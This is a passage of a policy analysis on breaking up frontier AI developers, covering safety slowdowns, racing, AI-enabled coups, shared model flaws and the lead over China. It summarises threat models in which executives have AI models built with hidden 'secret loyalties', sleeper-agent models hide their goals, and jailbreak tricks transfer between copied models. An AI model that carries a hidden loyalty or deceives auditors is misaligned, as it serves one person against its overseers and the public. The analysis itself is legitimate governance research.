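China also limits what American companies can achieve alone. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If he is right, the most important agreement would be between the American and Chinese governments, and the number of American developers matters much less.

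A government can also order companies to slow down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends starting with a temporary mandatory pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. It argues that the United States could already do this with little preparation. Under such an order, a breakup would add one more company to inspect, but no company could block the slowdown by refusing to join.

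### Whom a slowdown would serve

A private agreement to slow down could be very profitable. Training would cost less, existing models would stay valuable for longer, and the leading companies would keep their positions. Amodei recommends coordination partly because it would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". An antitrust lawyer could quote that against him, but keeping their commercial advantage is also a reason companies might honor the agreement.

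Some of the companies' actions go against their own interests enough to suggest that the companies are sincere. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, and outside evaluators with office badges could find embarrassing things. But Anthropic went public two months after the essay, and a reputation for caution may help it attract customers and staff.

The terms of an agreement to slow down don't clearly show whether the leading companies want safety or a monopoly. If only the leaders slowed down, companies a few months behind would soon catch up, so leaders trying to protect a monopoly would need rules that also bind their followers. A slowdown for safety would need those rules too, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous if a follower builds it. Ferguson is right that regulation combined with an exemption could entrench the leading companies, but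 a sincere safety plan would look roughly the same.

A better test is who sets the limits and who can end them. Companies that chose the limits in private could adjust them to suit their products. If a public body set the limits after independent testing and reviewed them regularly, the companies might still profit, but with much less control over how.

### Why one more developer might matter little

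Supporters of breakups can reply that independent companies watch each other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which customers abandon a developer that is caught ignoring safety. Suppose two companies share a market worth 100, and precautions cost 10. If both are careful, each earns 50 − 10 = 40. If one ignores safety and therefore works twice as fast, it takes two-thirds of the market, or 67, unless it is caught. Once the chance of being caught passes 40%, it can expect to earn less than it would if both were careful.

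More competitors could raise the chance of exposing the careless company. If each had an independent 20% chance of doing so, two would catch it 36% of the time and three 49% of the time, enough to deter it in this example. The formula is the same as for leaks, but here a higher probability improves safety.

AI developers can rarely observe each other's internal work. When Amodei discussed OpenAI's accident, he called it a problem for the whole industry rather than using it to win customers. Evaluators and departing staff are probably better than competitors at finding hidden failures. An additional company would help departing staff, though, by giving them another place to work.

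Competition can also spread safety practices. Amodei says that when new employees tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, those companies become more interested in it. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators may be an example. Amodei is one executive describing his own company's influence, and he accepts that commercial pressure in the opposite direction is "very real".

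An extra developer could also help regulators, because two successors that began with the same model would make an unusually good comparison. If one later had many more security failures, a regulator could look for the differences in training or management that caused them. This would work for small, frequent failures, but a catastrophe might happen before there was anything to compare.

Finally, the leading developers already compete fiercely. The employees' statement in July described pressure so strong that no company felt able to slow down alone. In the fierce version of the race model, a sixth team adds very little danger. If the leaders are nearly level, splitting one of them removes hardly any of the lead that would let it be careful. The loss would be greater if one company had a long lead and used it for safety. Even then, the safety benefit would be partly offset because being ahead,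 as Amodei concedes, "also accelerates the field".

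## Whether a breakup would reduce the danger of abused power

A developer far ahead of its competitors could use its lead to test its models carefully, but its leaders could also use that lead to take power. This danger is the best safety argument for breaking up a leading developer, because it comes from concentration itself. The main works on this danger mostly discuss whether to merge developers or share AI more widely, so they apply to breakups only indirectly.

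### How a small group could seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the fullest version of the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of very advanced AI. Their argument concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at hacking, strategy and weapons design.

1. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders. AI systems that replace these people might obey a single person.
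2. Once AI can do AI research without human help, progress may accelerate so much that a small lead becomes enormous.
3. The leading developer's chief executive, or an official who oversees the company, could then use its strongest models without the usual safeguards, while everyone else has much weaker ones.
4. This person could tell the AI to build *secret loyalties* into later models, which would seem to obey the law but would serve that person when it mattered.
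5. If armies adopted those models, the person could use them to stage a coup. Alternatively, the person could hack the armies' own AI systems or secretly build weapons.

The size of the lead matters most in step 2. Davidson thought slower progress was more likely, but estimated a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI took over AI research. At that pace, nine times the recent one, a one-month lead would put a company's models as far ahead as a nine-month lead does now. A four-month lead would be like the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

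Coup plotters would not need to control the whole army. Forethought cites a 1967 coup in Dahomey (now Benin) that took 60 soldiers and a 1981 coup in Ghana that took ten. Such small groups can succeed if the rest of the army does not intervene.

A company could also escape legal control more slowly, by becoming too rich to govern. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes a developer that keeps a monopoly on the best AI and outgrows the rest of the world economy. As an invented example, suppose a company produces 1% of the world's output and doubles its output every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year. The company would produce half of the world's output after about seven years and 99% after about fourteen. A government that got most of its taxes from this company would have less reason to listen to voters. But no company close to that size has grown this fast,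 and the calculation assumes that no competitor catches up. 80,000 Hours calls such routes to power "quite speculative".

### One Western project or several

Some American policymakers have considered the opposite of a breakup. In 2024 a commission set up by Congress called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI, named after the programme that built the first atomic bombs. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Davidson and Hadshar, examines what would happen if Western countries merged all their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual job a person can.

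Merging Western companies into a single project would end the racing between them, though teams inside the project might still compete. The effect on the race with China is less clear. Pooling chips could lengthen the Western lead and leave more time to pause at a dangerous moment, but China might respond by speeding up. A single project could probably protect its model weights better, but spies would also try harder to steal them.

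A single project would more clearly increase the danger of abused power. It would have no competitors able to expose its misconduct and less reason to sell its best AI to outsiders. It would probably also work more closely with the government, since the president can pay more attention to one project than to five.

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that a merger would probably do more harm than good, but they are very unsure. They put the risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10%, and someone with a higher estimate might accept more concentrated power in exchange for less racing. They also think how well projects are governed matters more than how many there are.

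These arguments support blocking mergers between leading developers more strongly than they support breaking those developers up, unless one of them pulls far ahead. Going from one developer to two creates the first outsider able to check the other's work, but going from five to six adds much less.

### One flaw everywhere

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, want to disperse AI for a different reason. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, criticises policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Like Stucke and Ezrachi, they worry about a flaw in a model that everyone uses, and they give the example of the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

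Suppose all of a country's power stations rely on one AI model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a flaw in it shuts them all down. If half of the stations switch to an unrelated model with the same risk, the chance of losing every station in the same year falls to 0.01%, while the chance of losing exactly half rises from zero to about 2%. On average, the country loses as many stations as before. The second model helps because losing every station is much more than twice as bad as losing half of them.

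Narayanan and Kapoor recommend *resilience*, meaning a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Much of this involves ordinary defences, such as better computer security, but they also favour more competition, open models and several regulators instead of one. They admit that dispersing AI this way could make a superintelligent system harder to control, but they would still do it cautiously and be ready to change course.

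Both arguments favour dispersed AI, but they rest on opposite expectations about how far ahead a leader can get. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan write that adversaries can match the most advanced abilities "within months". If this remains true and progress does not accelerate sharply, no company will have exclusive access to those abilities for long, and a breakup would mainly help against shared flaws. If Davidson's faster scenario is right, a breakup could matter much more, but it would have to happen before one company got far ahead. It might come too late, because the Bell case took nine years and the acceleration Davidson fears could take four months.

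### What a breakup would change

Splitting a developer in two doubles the number of chief executives who might try to seize power. If each is as likely to try as the original chief executive was, the split reduces the total danger only if it more than halves each one's chance of success.

A breakup could well reduce the danger of abused power. Each successor would have half the chips and could run only half as many copies of its AI. More importantly, another company would have an equally capable model. Forethought points out that if one developer is far ahead, nobody outside it has enough expertise to check its models for secret loyalties. After a split, auditors could use one successor's AI to examine the other's, and an army that bought from both could have the two systems monitor each other.

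For a breakup to reduce the danger of abused power, the two successors have to stay close in capability. If both received the model weights, they would start out equal, but a small difference could grow quickly once AI did most of the research. The successor that pulled ahead could then buy more chips, lobby for rules that held its rival back, or sabotage its rival's training runs.

Splitting only one of several leading developers could give a competitor a dangerous lead. By the earlier estimates, a successor with half the compute would fall at least three months behind where the undivided company would have been. Suppose an undivided competitor that had been level with that company automated its research three months before the successors did. If its progress then ran at nine times the recent pace, it would be more than two years of progress ahead by the time the successors automated theirs.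 A breakup meant to prevent a seizure of power should therefore start with a developer that is clearly ahead, or divide all the leaders at about the same time.

A breakup also needs to put different people in charge of the successors if it is to reduce the danger of abused power. If a court split Anthropic by giving every shareholder the same stake in both successors, the co-founders would keep their narrow voting majority on general matters in both. Independent staff can also guard against abuse by refusing or reporting orders, but this safeguard weakens as AI replaces them.

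Even with separate owners and staff, the successors would still depend on the same suppliers. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% by value in early 2026, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of the production of the most advanced chips at around 90%. A horizontal breakup of a developer would not change either share. If chips were scarce, Nvidia could decide which successor pulled ahead by choosing which to supply.

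#### When the danger comes from the government

A breakup helps least if a government can command all the successor companies. Having more companies makes it harder for officials to work closely with each one, but a president planning a coup might need only one willing supplier. If each developer independently had an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them would refuse would fall from 33% with five developers to 26% with six.

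Having more developers protects against a government that abuses its power only if the developers that refuse to help it can also stop one that agrees. Forethought therefore recommends that armies buy AI from several developers and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The suppliers' systems must also be built on different underlying models, since otherwise one corrupted model could control them all.

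Governments can also pressure developers that refuse. Kapoor and Narayanan call Anthropic's designation as a "supply chain risk" a worrying example of state control over AI. A company half the size might find this pressure harder to resist, particularly if it depended on government contracts.

### Faults that the successors inherit

Two copies of a model have the same weights, so they start with the same faults. A trick that makes one copy ignore its safeguards will usually work on the other. In the power station example, if the two models were copies from the same developer, the chance of losing every station would go back up to 1%.

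The danger would be greater if a developer's model were secretly loyal to the company's chief executive. A court that gave both successors a copy of the model would unknowingly give the executive influence over both companies, and the new owners and managers might not know either.

Further training would not necessarily remove the loyalty. Forethought warns that developers could adapt one disloyal model into many systems, and that the model's designer could make the loyalty survive those changes. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they have a chance to act on them.

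Training a new model from scratch would be safer, but the successor companies would probably start with the same data and use the old model to help with the research. If the old model had a secret loyalty, it could then pass that loyalty on to the next generation of models at both companies. After a year or so the companies' products might be quite different, but they could share hidden faults for much longer.

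A court could reduce this problem by ordering a thorough audit before anyone copied the weights. It could also require the successors to build their next models with separate data and without help from the old model. This would make them more independent, but it would slow them down and might let another developer pull ahead.

Shared faults do have one advantage. If one successor finds a weakness, it can warn the other, which can often use the same fix.

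### The lead over China

Opponents of breakups object that dividing American developers would give the lead to foreign ones, most likely Chinese. This is a serious objection when the concern is abuse of power, because an American breakup would do nothing to limit a foreign ruler. Forethought thinks that whoever seized power in the leading country might be able to dominate the rest of the world.

Breaking up one developer would barely affect the American lead over China, because the other American developers would remain near the front. Breaking up all the leading developers at once could eliminate most or all of that lead. By Raschka's calculation, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind in early December 2026. Halving the American developers' compute would delay them by three to five months, so the Chinese model could catch up or lead by up to two months.

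The real American lead is probably longer, because the gap is wider on private tests and American developers keep some models unreleased. Chinese developers would also slow down to the extent that they learn from American models. But China's best unreleased models may be better than those it publishes.

The objection is much weaker against vertical separation, because that need not take compute away from a model developer. It also matters less if a short lead brings little advantage. Kapoor and Narayanan expect new abilities to spread within months whichever country is ahead, so they would rather use that time to strengthen defences.

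Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, argues that long-term American leadership needs a "diversified, contestable, and competitive market". The rise in patents after the Bell breakup supports this view. However, much of that benefit took several years to appear, while a developer would lose half its compute on the day of the split. A breakup could therefore strengthen American AI in the 2030s and still be dangerous if the next two years decide who leads.

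In an emergency, the American government could pool the successor companies' chips, which would still be under its control. That might preserve America's lead, but it would create the single, closely supervised project that worries Davidson and Hadshar. The Cold War weakened the Allied breakups in a similar way.

### Other ways to limit power

Several measures could reduce the same dangers without dividing a company. The table compares them with a horizontal breakup.

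| Measure | Against a company's leaders | Against a government | Against hidden flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal breakup | Helps if the successors stay close in capability | Helps little if it can command them all | Helps little until the models differ |
| Outside audits | Help if auditors see data and code | Help if auditors are independent of it | Help directly |
| Limits on internal use | Help if they bind executives | Help if they bind officials | Help little |
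| Access rules | Help by giving others similar AI | Help if legislators and courts get access | Can spread flaws by spreading one model |
| Public ownership | Lets the public's representatives replace managers | May give it more control | Makes little difference |
| Public developer | Gives outsiders an alternative | Depends on who runs it | Helps if its models are independent |

#### Audits and limits on use

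Outside audits deal with secret loyalties most directly. Forethought wants auditors to examine a model's internal workings, its training data, and preferably the code and its change history. The outside evaluators Anthropic has begun to admit could do some of this work. They would struggle most with a developer whose AI was far enough ahead to hide a loyalty from them. Audits therefore work better when several developers have similar abilities, which is a reason to combine audits with competition.

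Limits on how a company uses its own AI have to apply to its most senior people. Many security rules protect a company from outsiders and junior staff, but a chief executive may be able to get an exception. Forethought proposes that several people approve sensitive or very large projects, that the company record how staff use its most powerful models, and that no small group of executives has much better AI than everyone else. A government could introduce such rules much faster than it could complete a breakup.

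#### Rules on access

Instead of splitting the leader, a government could stop it from getting too far ahead. Forethought suggests making the leader sell cheap access to models that are nearly as good as its best. It could also have to sell other AGI developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. (Effective compute counts better methods as well as more chips.)

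Effective compute grows by a factor of about 14 a year, if one combines the earlier figures for chips and methods. At that rate a tenfold gap equals

ln 10 / ln 14 ≈ 0.87 years, or about ten and a half months.

If growth became nine times as fast, the leader would gain a tenfold lead in about five weeks and would then have to start selling better weights. The rule would still limit the gap in capability, whereas the gap between two successor companies could grow without limit. But the rule would allow a larger gap than the leading developers have now, and every sale would give one more company weights to protect.

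If a model is too dangerous to sell, the developer could share it with a few trusted outsiders, such as auditors, courts and legislators from more than one party. 80,000 Hours also suggests building data centres in democracies other than the United States, which would spread the power to run AI across several governments.

#### Public ownership and public developers

Public ownership is a riskier way to control a company's leaders. Under Sanders's plan for the public to own half of each of the biggest AI companies, the public's representatives could replace a chief executive who abused the company's power. But if the president chose those representatives, one person might control all the companies. A safer version would divide the votes among several independent bodies, or give the public a share of the profits but no votes.

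A public developer would add a competitor without breaking up existing companies. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, proposes a "research commons" with enough resources to compete with private companies. This would give researchers somewhere else to do advanced work, but they would need enormous computing power, and openly publishing the best models would also spread dangerous abilities.

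Governments could also build AGI together, an option that Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores. The partner countries could stop any one president from taking control, as long as they could cut off something the project needed. If all the chips were in one country, its government could ignore the other partners.

#### Rules and rivals

Kapoor and Narayanan think governments need stronger reasons to restrict companies when the harm is only predicted and milder measures could prevent it. By this standard, a government worried about future coups should try audits, limits on use and access rules before a breakup.

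A breakup has one advantage over rules, which a company or government can ignore or repeal once it becomes powerful enough. Forethought makes this point about a single project, whose checks would depend on policy, whereas companies with competitors have to share their AI to stay in business. An equally capable competitor would be harder to get rid of than an auditor, but only if it were still equally capable when someone tried to take power.
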